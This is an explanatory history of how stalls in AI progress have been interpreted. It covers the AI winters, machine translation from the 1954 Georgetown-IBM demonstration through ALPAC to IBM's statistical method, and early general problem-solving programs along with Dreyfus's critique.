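# What stalled AI progress has been taken to prove

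## What counts as a stall and how people explain one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as understanding language, recognising what is in a picture or playing chess. The field took its name from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and some of its founders soon predicted when they would reach their goals. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took about forty, as Garvey (2018) recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. Early progress toward many other goals also slowed or stopped for years, and people drew conclusions from these stalls. Some decided that researchers lacked an essential idea. Others blamed slow computers or a shortage of examples to learn from, and a few thought the goal was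 out of reach. Most of those stalls have since ended, so it is possible to check who was right.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, shifts the weights a little to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. In symbolic AI, the rival tradition that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s, programmers write explicit rules. A benchmark is a fixed test, such as a set of pictures with known labels, that researchers can use to compare systems built years apart. Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run a program.

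### Results, money and reputation

In this report, a stall is a period when measured performance on a goal barely improves despite work on it. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI. Results, funding and reputation can change independently, so a winter doesn't prove a stall, though writers often treat it as proof.

Federal funding for AI research rose in the 1980s despite disappointing results. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, puts this spending at $106 million in 1984 and $274 million in 1988. Much of the increase came from the Strategic Computing Program, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program's contractors had trouble meeting its milestones during those years.

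In the 1990s, AI technology advanced while funding and conference attendance fell. DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for its basic AI research, fell from $35 million a year to $22 million between 1991 and 1996. *Between the Booms*, a column by the historian of computing Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Yet by 1996 commercial machines were reading the handwritten digits on bank cheques with technology from Bell Labs, and by the end of the decade an ordinary home computer could take dictation.

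AI's reputation changes separately from the underlying work because the names for that work change. Companies that had built "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, kept using the same basic idea in the 1990s but called it business logic. Neural network researchers preferred the term "machine learning". In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh treats AI as a brand that can be tarnished and that has covered quite different techniques in different decades. Counting how often the words "artificial intelligence" appear in print therefore measures the brand.

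### The two winters

The phrase "AI winter" was in use by 1984. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed whether the AI boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, is the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing program collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", Japan's rival Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, every start-up fails, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this condition the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter, the hypothesis that soot from a nuclear war would chill the planet. McDermott thought neither the worst case nor a milder version of it was very likely.

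Most of that scenario concerns money and names. Roger Schank, also of Yale, had nearly the opposite worry. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on, and Schank complained that people were leaving the hard scientific problems for applied work. On his account, the science could stall during a boom. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built the best-known commercial expert system, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. He was wrong. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, that the market for expert systems collapsed and that by the end of the decade the worst case was coming true much as described.

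The AI winters are usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, according to the Wikipedia article that Haigh disputes. He accepts the second winter but thinks it lasted about two decades. It may not have happened everywhere, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He argues that the first winter never happened. In the standard story, the Lighthill report of 1973, a sceptical survey written for Britain's research council, set off a collapse of support that spread abroad. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh checked this story against the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so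 AI was growing faster than the rest of computing, and by the end one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The term "artificial intelligence" also grew steadily more common in Google's corpus of printed English through the 1970s. Its use stopped rising only in the mid-1960s, which most histories count as a golden age.

The reply is that the leading laboratories did lose money. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that DARPA felt duped by researchers' promises, decided to teach some of them a lesson, and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year "to almost nothing". Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford remembered the period as the "end of Eden". The National Research Council gives a milder account, in which DARPA's money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". In the Council's account, demand for interim reports and tangible results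 grew after Congress restricted the military to research of direct military use, and the real losses fell on robotics and on the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed itself heavily to robots. It is hard to choose between these accounts, because Moravec's figure is a recollection and the Council's history, by its own description, drew little on the agencies' records. Haigh grants that the elite sites may have suffered, but he notes that their researchers were also the people most likely to give the keynotes and write the memoirs, so the field could come to remember a bad decade at a few laboratories as one that affected everyone.

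Other histories differ on which years were bad. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, notes that the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig dates "a dose of reality" to 1966–1973, while the historian and AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

Haigh can be right that there was no winter in the 1970s, and AI may still have stalled, because none of this evidence measures results. A society's membership can triple while programs get no better at understanding English, and something close to that seems to have happened. Muehlhauser cites Danny Hillis, who recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he was a freshman in 1974. By Hillis's account, the problems looked harder when he returned a few years later as a graduate student, because methods that had worked in simple demonstrations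 did not carry over to larger tasks.

### Six explanations

The 1984 panel also disagreed about why the hard problems stayed hard. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State blamed weak theories of knowledge and "even weaker theories of how to use them", and objected to people who looked at existing systems and assumed that more of the same would be enough. Schank put more stress on labour, saying that somebody would have to put tremendous amounts of knowledge into the programs or get the programs to learn it. Explanations of this kind return in every later stall, and they imply different ways of ending it.

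| Explanation | What is lacking | What should end the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Missing principle | A necessary idea that nobody has found | A new idea, perhaps even on existing machines and data |
| Too little compute | Calculation | Faster or more numerous machines running known methods |
| Too little data | Examples to learn from, or recorded knowledge | More of either, given to known methods |
| Impossible goal | Nothing that anyone could supply | Nothing, or only a different kind of program |
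| Too little money or effort | People at work on the problem | More staff and funding, with ideas, machines and data as before |
| A measure that hid progress | A test that registers partial gains | A better test, on which older systems turn out to have been improving all along |

The last two explain the stall without supposing any deep obstacle. The sixth is easy to overlook. When a program can only win or lose a contest, it is hard to tell from its losses that it is getting close to winning. Garvey calls the 1996 loss of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the lowest point in AI's history, but Deep Blue won the rematch the following year.

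People seldom hold any of these views in a pure form. John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, said in 1977 that progress would take "conceptual breakthroughs", specifically "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He was mostly describing a missing principle, with some need for more effort, and he thought the wait could be anywhere from five to 500 years. The impossible-goal explanation can mean that no machine could ever reach the goal, or only that the kind of program people have been writing can't. The second version is hard to tell apart from the missing-principle explanation. Some philosophers also argue from the nature of meaning or consciousness that machines cannot think, but those arguments don't depend on whether progress has slowed.

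### Brooks's list

Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who then ran MIT's AI laboratory, set out the choice more openly than most. In *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay in *Nature*, Brooks (2001) granted that AI was already in use everywhere, from web search to the scheduling of airport gates. But it bothered him that neither AI nor artificial life, a sister field that simulates evolution and reproduction, had made anything a person could mistake for a living organism for more than an instant. Although scientists could accurately model fluids, planetary motion and nuclear explosions, their models of living systems never worked as well as the originals.

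Brooks offered four possible reasons. Researchers might have a few parameters wrong. For example, neural networks might do better with five layers of units than with the three then standard, or simulated evolution with a population of 100,000 instead of a thousand. Researchers might already know all the right components but not have put enough of them together to pass some threshold of complexity. Computers might still be too slow. Or the models might lack something "fundamental and currently unimagined".

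He thought the wrong-parameters idea unlikely because somebody would have stumbled on the right combination by now, and he doubted that a complexity threshold could be the problem in so many different parts of biology at once. He could not dismiss slow computers as an explanation, because of Deep Blue. It had no strategic planning and used the same kind of search as the programs Kasparov had faced in the late 1980s, only much deeper and faster. Yet the extra speed came across as a new quality, and Kasparov said that it played "as though it had a plan".

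Brooks spent most of the essay on the unimagined ingredient. He compared the situation to simulating elastic objects without knowing about mass. The objects would fall correctly, and the error would show only when they collided. The missing ingredient might be new physics, or just a mathematical idea as unthreatening as computation, which a good nineteenth-century mathematician could have learned in a few days. By the time of *Beyond Computation* (2002), Brooks had made this his working hypothesis and was reorganising his research around it. He thought people who studied complex systems were stuck where astronomers had been before calculus.

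Most usefully, Brooks suggested how to tell the answers apart afterwards. If the problem was parameters, complexity or computing power, great progress should follow as soon as someone found the fix, and the details would not particularly surprise anyone. If something fundamental was missing, progress would require new ways of thinking. He gave computer vision as a possible case, since it might need an unknown organising principle before it could recognise objects in general.

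In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet greatly outperformed every other entrant in the ImageNet picture-recognition contest. It was a deep network, meaning it had many layers, and Brooks had used depth to illustrate the wrong-parameters explanation, which he thought unlikely. AlexNet's success doesn't prove that explanation correct, because the network also ran on graphics processors, an inexpensive source of parallel calculation, and combined several newer techniques. Networks of this type also need a great deal of training data, which is not on Brooks's list. He argued that somebody would have stumbled on the right settings, which assumes that people had the means to try them.

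### The test for each case

It is hard to tell why progress stalled from the event that ended the stall, because several things usually arrive together, as they did with AlexNet. An account of each historical case therefore has to cover what people supplied, what happened next, and what they had supplied earlier without effect. An explanation counts as vindicated when supplying the supposedly missing ingredient ended the stall and supplying other things had not.

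The question about earlier attempts matters most, and it takes some care because computing can get cheaper without giving researchers more of it to use. Between 1975 and the early 1990s, the price of a given amount of computing power fell about a thousandfold (a doubling every 18 months for 15 years is ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024). But Brooks points out that nearly all of that gain went into replacing shared mainframes with a machine on every desk, so the computing power available to an individual scientist hardly changed. If a goal in AI stood still during those years, that doesn't show that compute wasn't the obstacle, because the experiments had hardly any more of it.

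Sometimes a stall has two causes. If an idea did nothing on the machines of its day, and faster machines did nothing without the idea, then both were missing, and the people who named either one were partly right. The missing-principle explanation needs a further check, because almost any success involves some new technique that its inventors can later describe as the crucial insight. Brooks's criterion helps distinguish an idea that would have surprised people who already knew the field from one they had known for years but been unable to use. A success would refute the impossible-goal explanation, but a continuing stall cannot confirm it, because the stall is also consistent with every rival explanation whose remedy nobody has yet tried.

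## Machine translation, 1954 to the 1990s

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, and the machine printed them in English. The story was on the front page of the *New York Times* the next morning. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) reported that the scholars and scientists behind the system believed it might greatly increase communication "within a few years". Léon Dostert, who ran the project at Georgetown University jointly with IBM, told reporters that machine translation in "important functional areas of several languages" might be an accomplished fact in five years, perhaps three.

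The program, which Hutchins (2004) described in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, had six rules and a dictionary of 250 stems and endings. Each Russian item had at most two English equivalents, and number codes determined which one the program printed and whether it swapped the order of neighbouring words. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "angle" or "coal". The program printed "angle" if the next ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Most of the sixty or so sentences came from organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns. Journalists preferred the twenty on other subjects, for which the team had written special dictionary entries and codes. None of the sentences contained a negative or was a question.

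Dostert wanted to attract funding, but it took two years and signs of Soviet interest to get it. In 1956 the Georgetown group received a grant through the National Science Foundation, with money from the Central Intelligence Agency. The group then studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. Elsewhere the field grew quickly. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University estimated that in 1952 the equivalent of about three people worldwide worked full-time on machine translation, at a cost of about $10,000 a year. By the end of 1958 there were between 200 and 250, at a cost of $3 million a year.

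### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation at MIT from 1951. In the autumn of 1958 he visited almost all the major American groups in the field. In the resulting survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he argued that many of them were wrong to aim for translation that was both fully automatic and as good as a qualified human translator's. He thought they could have either but not both, and gave his reasons in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

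The appendix centers on one sentence in a very short story, "The box was in the pen." Little John has been looking for his toy box, finally finds it there, and is very happy. If "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without noticing a choice. A translator also has to pick one, because hardly any other language is likely to have a single word for both.

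The usual remedy was to have the program look at the surrounding words. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had suggested this in a memorandum he sent to about two hundred acquaintances in July 1949, which started much of the research. Weaver wrote that one could decide the meaning of an ambiguous word by seeing enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who also use what they already know. The deciding fact, that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen, appears nowhere in the story about John. Relying on which words tend to occur together doesn't work either. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, so a program that takes "inkstand" as a sign of the writing instrument will get the first right and the second wrong.

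Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone should put the missing knowledge into the machine. He thought this would require a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and he called the idea "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. If you know that a room contains exactly eight chairs, you also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People don't keep all this in memory but infer it when they need it. He granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to have it make them when a person would.

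He had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that if they occur at all, somebody has to check the output before anyone can rely on it, so the process is no longer fully automatic.

Bar-Hillel also argued that partial success makes the remaining work look smaller than it is. His example was a Russian sentence of twenty words, most with several English renderings, giving the sentence a few tens of thousands of possible versions. A program that settles all but four words, and leaves three renderings for each of those, cuts the number to about eighty. This eliminates nearly all the versions, but picking one out of eighty still takes more than six yes-or-no decisions, compared with about fifteen for picking one out of 30,000, and the remaining words are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80%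 fallacy" for the belief that the last fifth of the work will take a quarter of the effort of the first four-fifths. He expected it to take many times as much, with a few per cent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

The appendix makes a weak claim and a much stronger one. The weak claim is that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not arrive "in the foreseeable future". The argument supports this well, because the task needs knowledge of the world, and nobody in 1960 knew how to give a machine that knowledge or make the machine use it. The strong claim is that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in the story. He offers little support for this beyond the word "chimerical". A method could exist even though nobody has proposed one. The example of the chairs, if anything, weakens his case, because people manage without storing infinitely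 many facts, and he had just granted that a machine might too.

Elsewhere in the survey, he doubted that machines would ever translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn, and at the end he mentioned that he had "left aside" speculation about a breakthrough from learning machines. With that exception, his strong claim covers only programs whose knowledge people have to write in. But he had no hopes for statistics, the method that eventually worked. He thought researchers had wasted time collecting word counts, and he didn't want a machine to choose between two renderings just because one was more frequent.

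### The ALPAC report

In April 1964 the American government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had all been paying for the research. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. The committee decided that the sponsors' motive had been practical, so it didn't judge machine translation as a science. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is largely about whether the government needed more translation from Russian and what the cheapest way to get it would be.

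The committee found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract, used about 300 of them in an average month, and charged $16 per thousand words of English. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division spent about $36 per thousand words of Russian on machine translation corrected by people, slightly less than its own staff translators cost and slightly more than outside contractors. The average document took 109 days, mostly because it waited in queues for correction and for the assembly of the final pages, whereas the cheaper service guaranteed fifty pages in fifteen days.

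The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. The Air Force system's list of plants included "onion/bow", because one Russian word means both and the program left the reader to choose. It also translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". Choosing "cells" in a biology article takes no deep knowledge of the world, so these systems were failing on problems much easier than Bar-Hillel's sentence.

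The psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, ran a more careful test, reported in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966). He took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book and drew 144 sentences at random. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated how intelligible each sentence was on a scale from one to nine, and no rater saw two versions of the same sentence. A five meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". The human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30 and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72, although some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones. To measure accuracy, the raters then read a careful translation of the original and judged how much it added to what they had understood. The results followed almost the same pattern,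 with the careful translation adding most where the sentence had been hardest to read.

The report put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at "some $20 million" over ten years, a figure that people have repeated ever since. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, found from the committee's own accounts that the total included three conferences, the cost of ALPAC itself, $1.36 million for linguistic work that even contemporaries did not count as machine translation, and nearly $12 million in military grants with no recipients listed. Much of the military money seems to have paid for computer equipment. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer to the truth, and agrees with the committee that the return was poor.

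ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", a judgement about usefulness and the near future. The committee asked Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, for his opinion and printed it. He thought fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that it needed basic knowledge nobody yet had, and that nobody could tell how long that would take. Yngve had written elsewhere that the field had met a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it translated. The committee thought it wise to press on "in the name of science", and said it might have felt differently about the practical work if the need had been pressing.

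The public and most other scientists took the report as proof that machine translation had failed. Interest in the subject became "almost shameful", as Hutchins puts it, and substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. The report had encouraged this reading by comparing the new samples with the 1954 sentences and observing that the older ones were more readable, which made it look as if the field had gone backwards in ten years of work. But the 1954 program had to handle only sentences chosen for it, while the later systems had to translate an article that nobody had prepared them for.

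The National Academy of Sciences worried that the report might end support for all computer research on language, and asked Pierce for a statement to go with it. Pierce, who three years later would write a scathing letter about speech recognition, recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on the computer study of language. He wanted a few large centres, because miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive" and the real difficulties showed up "only above a certain scale" of grammar, dictionary and corpus (a body of text collected for study). This was a good guess about what was missing, but Pierce expected linguists to use the corpus to check their theories and did not suggest that a machine might learn from it directly.

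### Waiting for linguistics

In about 1970 the Air Force paid for a second opinion, *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. Lehmann and Stachowitz collected the views of some twenty specialists, who agreed that computers were no longer a serious obstacle and that "the essential remaining problem is language". All the study's recommendations were for research in linguistics.

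The specialists disagreed about how far off success was. Paul Garvin, who had devised the linguistic rules for the 1954 demonstration, thought the basic problems were known and that acceptable translations were five to ten years away, given enough money. The linguist John Ross thought that even "Birds sing" was full of unsolved problems. The head of the Russian system at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory rated its output as about 80 per cent complete. Bar-Hillel, who also attended, put it at 35 to 40 per cent and expected five years of sustained linguistic work to add 15 points. One participant remarked that Bar-Hillel was judging whether the output was readable, while Oak Ridge was judging whether scientists learned something from it. The scientists evidently did learn from it, since they kept ordering more translations.

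Research continued in some places. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) lists the systems that came into use over the next decade, including Systran, which the US Air Force installed in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976, and Météo, a Canadian program that translated weather reports. For most of the 1980s, large projects in Europe and Japan followed the specialists' advice. Their programs analysed the grammar and meaning of a sentence, converted it to an intermediate form and generated the translation from that, sometimes using a store of facts. These systems were useful, especially on narrow subjects or when people corrected their output, but nobody built a general system whose translations needed no editing.

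### IBM's statistical method

The break came from IBM researchers who had worked on speech recognition. In 1990 *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, by Brown, Cocke and colleagues, returned to a proposal in Weaver's memorandum to attack translation with statistics and information theory. Others had soon dropped that idea, giving theoretical reasons. The IBM group believed that the "true obstacles" had been weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text. Since 1950 computers had become about a hundred thousand times faster, and large collections of text were now easy to get.

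The method treats any English sentence as a possible translation of any French one. Given a French sentence T, it looks for the most probable English sentence S, which by Bayes' theorem is the one that maximizes Pr(S) × Pr(T | S). The language model gives Pr(S), the probability that someone would produce S, regardless of the French sentence. The translation model gives Pr(T | S), the probability that a translator who started from S would have written T.

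Take the French sentence *Jean aime Marie* and three candidates, with figures invented for illustration:

| English candidate | Language model (chances in a million) | Translation model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Mary loves John | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Loves John Mary | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |

The language model cannot separate "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", because both are equally good English. The translation model can, because it assigns a higher probability when words near the start of one sentence match words near the start of the other. It also assigns a fairly high probability to "Loves John Mary", which has the right words only slightly out of place, but the language model assigns that sentence a very low one. Neither model has to be very good by itself, and neither contains a rule of grammar.

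Both models got their probabilities by counting. The language model that IBM used for translation recorded how often each word followed each other word. The translation model needed pairs of matching French and English sentences. These came from the proceedings of Canada's parliament, which the law requires in both languages. The group extracted some three million pairs from about 100 million words of English and the matching French.

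The pairs don't show which word matches which, so the program starts by treating every match as equally likely and then improves its estimates. Suppose it has "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*. *La* appears with "the" both times, so that match becomes more probable. This leaves *maison* as the better match for "house", and another round of counting strengthens both matches. The program found from 40,000 real pairs that "not" usually becomes two French words, most often *ne* and *pas*. It also gave *bravo* a probability of 0.992 as the French for "hear", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

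To test translation itself, the group limited the task to the 1,000 most common English words and 1,700 French ones. They trained the translation model on 117,000 sentence pairs and gave the system 73 new French sentences. Four translations matched the official English version exactly, 18 had the same meaning in other words, and 13 were legitimate translations with a somewhat different meaning. Brown and colleagues counted these 35, or 48 per cent of the total, as successes. Of the rest, 27 were ungrammatical and 11 made sense but mistranslated the French. Correcting the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the translations from scratch.

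These results were modest. The group called the task very simple, and the researchers graded the translations themselves. The system was much worse than a human translator, but its translation model had used about one per cent of the available data, and the group could expect more data to improve it. Rule-based systems were harder to improve because people had to write each new rule.

### Who was right

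Statistical systems came to dominate research after 2000, which Hutchins attributes mainly to large collections of text, free software and accepted ways of scoring the output automatically. From about 2014 neural networks began to replace the tables of word probabilities, and Google started moving its public translation service to them in 2016. The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, first appeared in 2017 as a translation system. Translation is now one of many things those language models can do. They do it well between languages with plenty of written text, but less well in languages with little text online. The same model with the same computing power does worse where it had fewer examples, which is evidence that data mattered.

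The outcome supports IBM's diagnosis that progress had required both more computing power and more data. Groups in the 1970s and 1980s had faster machines but used them to run hand-written rules, so faster machines alone were not enough. IBM later blamed computers for the delay, but the specialists of 1970 could call them adequate because looking words up in a dictionary takes far less computing than estimating millions of probabilities. A new idea played a smaller part. Weaver had proposed statistics in 1949, but the procedure for learning from unmatched pairs dates from the 1970s, and IBM took it from speech recognition. A research group with a 1990 computer and the Canadian proceedings would still have needed that procedure.

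The evidence is weaker for the view that machine translation was waiting for a better theory of language. Linguists produced a good deal of theory between 1966 and 1990, but the stall continued, and the system that ended it treated a sentence as a string of words with no structure. Lack of money is harder to rule out as a cause, since Lehmann and Stachowitz reported that most American groups could do little more than update their old systems. But sponsors had been generous before 1966, Europe and Japan kept funding research afterwards, and the well-funded projects mostly used rules too.

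Bar-Hillel was right about more than his critics usually admit. His forecast for the foreseeable future held for decades. IBM's system translated one sentence at a time and had no information about playpens, so it could not have handled the story about John, and the progress that resumed in 1990 did not meet his objection. He was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world and that the last part of the work would take far longer than the first. He also warned that a system built to produce smooth text would sometimes make errors its readers could not detect, which is still a reason to have a person check a contract or a medical leaflet.

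Bar-Hillel was wrong that a machine could not acquire the knowledge. Language models now routinely resolve ambiguities like the one in his story. His own sentence has become a poor test, because it is famous and will have been in their training data, but they also handle new, unpublished examples. Nobody wrote them the universal encyclopedia he had in mind, though people did later try to build stores of common sense by hand. The models acquired the relevant knowledge about boxes and pens from text, as a by-product of learning to predict words. Bar-Hillel had assumed that somebody would have to put this kind of knowledge in. The only alternative he could see was a machine that learns, which he had decided not to discuss.

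## General problem-solving programs, 1956 to 1990

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted a program that could work on any precisely stated problem, not just a single task such as translation. They started with logic. By 1957 the Logic Theorist, which they wrote with the programmer J. C. Shaw, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Simon announced that year that there were "now in the world machines that think", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser records that ten years later Marvin Minsky of MIT was still convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation.

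### How the General Problem Solver worked

In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) tried to extend the method beyond logic to any problem. The user gives their program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), a starting situation, a goal, and a list of operators, actions that turn one situation into another. GPS compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an operator that reduces it. If an obstacle prevents it from using that operator, GPS makes removing the obstacle a new goal and repeats the process. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

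Their everyday example, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), is a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is distance, which a car can change. The car won't start, so it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent needs a telephone to tell them.

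GPS could solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. This is a toy problem because there are only 32 ways to divide the six people and the boat between two banks, and the rules forbid some of those, so a program could try them all. The puzzle still poses a difficulty for a program that always reduces the difference from the goal, because the shortest solution takes eleven crossings, and the sixth brings two people back to the side they are trying to leave.

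### The combinatorial explosion

Suppose a problem offers ten choices at each step and takes ten steps to solve. There are ten billion possible sequences, so a machine that tries 1,000 a second needs about 116 days to try them all. A machine a thousand times faster finishes in under three hours, but in 116 days it can search only three steps further, because each extra step multiplies the work by ten.

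| Steps to the solution | Sequences | At 1,000 a second | At 1,000,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 billion | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| 13 | 10 trillion | 317 years | 116 days |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 3.2 billion years | 3.2 million years |

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Newell and Simon meant to avoid it with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but sometimes fail. A rule that throws out seven of the ten choices at each step leaves 59,049 sequences of ten steps, which the slower machine can try in a minute. In 116 days it could search nearly 21 steps deep. A good rule therefore extends the search far more than a faster machine does, but someone has to devise the rule, and it may throw out the right choice.

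The table applies to programs that try every sequence, so it does not show that a problem has no shortcut. Dreyfus (1965) points out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 *Principia* theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics. That part of logic has a mechanical procedure for finding proofs, but most problems that people care about have no such procedure, or none that anyone knows.

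GPS depended on Newell, Shaw and Simon for the rules that kept its search small. For logic problems, they sorted its twelve operators into eight "essential" ones, which change an expression a lot, and four "inessential" ones, which do things like reverse the order of two symbols. The program could then solve a simplified version of the problem with the essential operators and use that solution as a plan. The quality of the plan therefore depended on their judgement in sorting the operators. Nobody had listed or sorted the operators for running a household.

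In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but by 1963 they were not. In December 1962 Newell reviewed the difficulties of organising problem-solving programs and admitted that most were "unsolved to some extent". By 1972 Dreyfus counted the abandonment of the General Problem Solver (GPS) among the field's failures.

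### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a talk that Dreyfus gave in 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell and Simon had also worked. Dreyfus had noticed that dramatic early success gave way to diminishing returns in game playing, problem solving and translation. Pattern recognition, the fourth area he surveyed, had been difficult from the start. Researchers saw the early successes as the start of continuous progress. Dreyfus replied that, by this standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon.

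Dreyfus thought the programs had stalled because people avoid the combinatorial explosion in a way the programs did not. He quotes a chess player thinking aloud, who begins by noticing that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended. Something about the whole board draws the player's attention to the rook, without his checking each piece in turn, and he starts "counting out" moves and replies only afterward. Dreyfus called this background awareness fringe consciousness. He added that people can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and can leave a meaning vague until the situation requires more precision.

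Dreyfus's best example is a bet on a horse race. A program might do well with the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just fought with the owner, and now and then such a fact decides the race. A program that checks every fact that could matter never finishes, and one that leaves some out in advance will sometimes miss the decisive one. This argument extends Bar-Hillel's objection about the universal encyclopedia, which Dreyfus had read, from translation to everything people do.

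Dreyfus's criticism went beyond the programs of 1965. He wrote that major progress on the hard problems "must await computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. He added in a footnote that machines able to do such things "could not be digital computers". He accepted that an artificial agent built from parts enough like a person's might work. He also knew that a digital computer can in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including a brain. But he argued that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take a prohibitive amount of time, so that part of his case depended on the speed of computers.

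Dreyfus was more careful in parts of the 1972 book. He wrote that he had argued only against programming a computer with "fully formed" adult intelligence. He said that whether a computer could start out like a child and learn was a question beyond the psychology and computing of the time. He plainly doubted that it could, because he thought that human bodies and needs organise the human world, and he saw no reason to think that anything without them could get access to it.

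Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, complaining that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to Bar-Hillel's judgment of "chimerical". In his 1972 table of intelligent activities, Dreyfus put riddles, the translation of ordinary language and the recognition of distorted patterns in one column and entered "None" under "Kinds of Program", but programs on digital computers now do all three.

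Dreyfus was largely right that programs would not do these tasks by following rules that somebody wrote down. The programs that succeeded were neural networks that learned from examples. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished that tradition, which took learning as its model of intelligence, from the one that took problem solving. His mistake in 1965 was to reason from the parts of the machine to the behaviour of the program. A digital computer works on exact, separate numbers, but a program that combines billions of them can still respond to a vague resemblance.

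### Lighthill's report and McCarthy's reply

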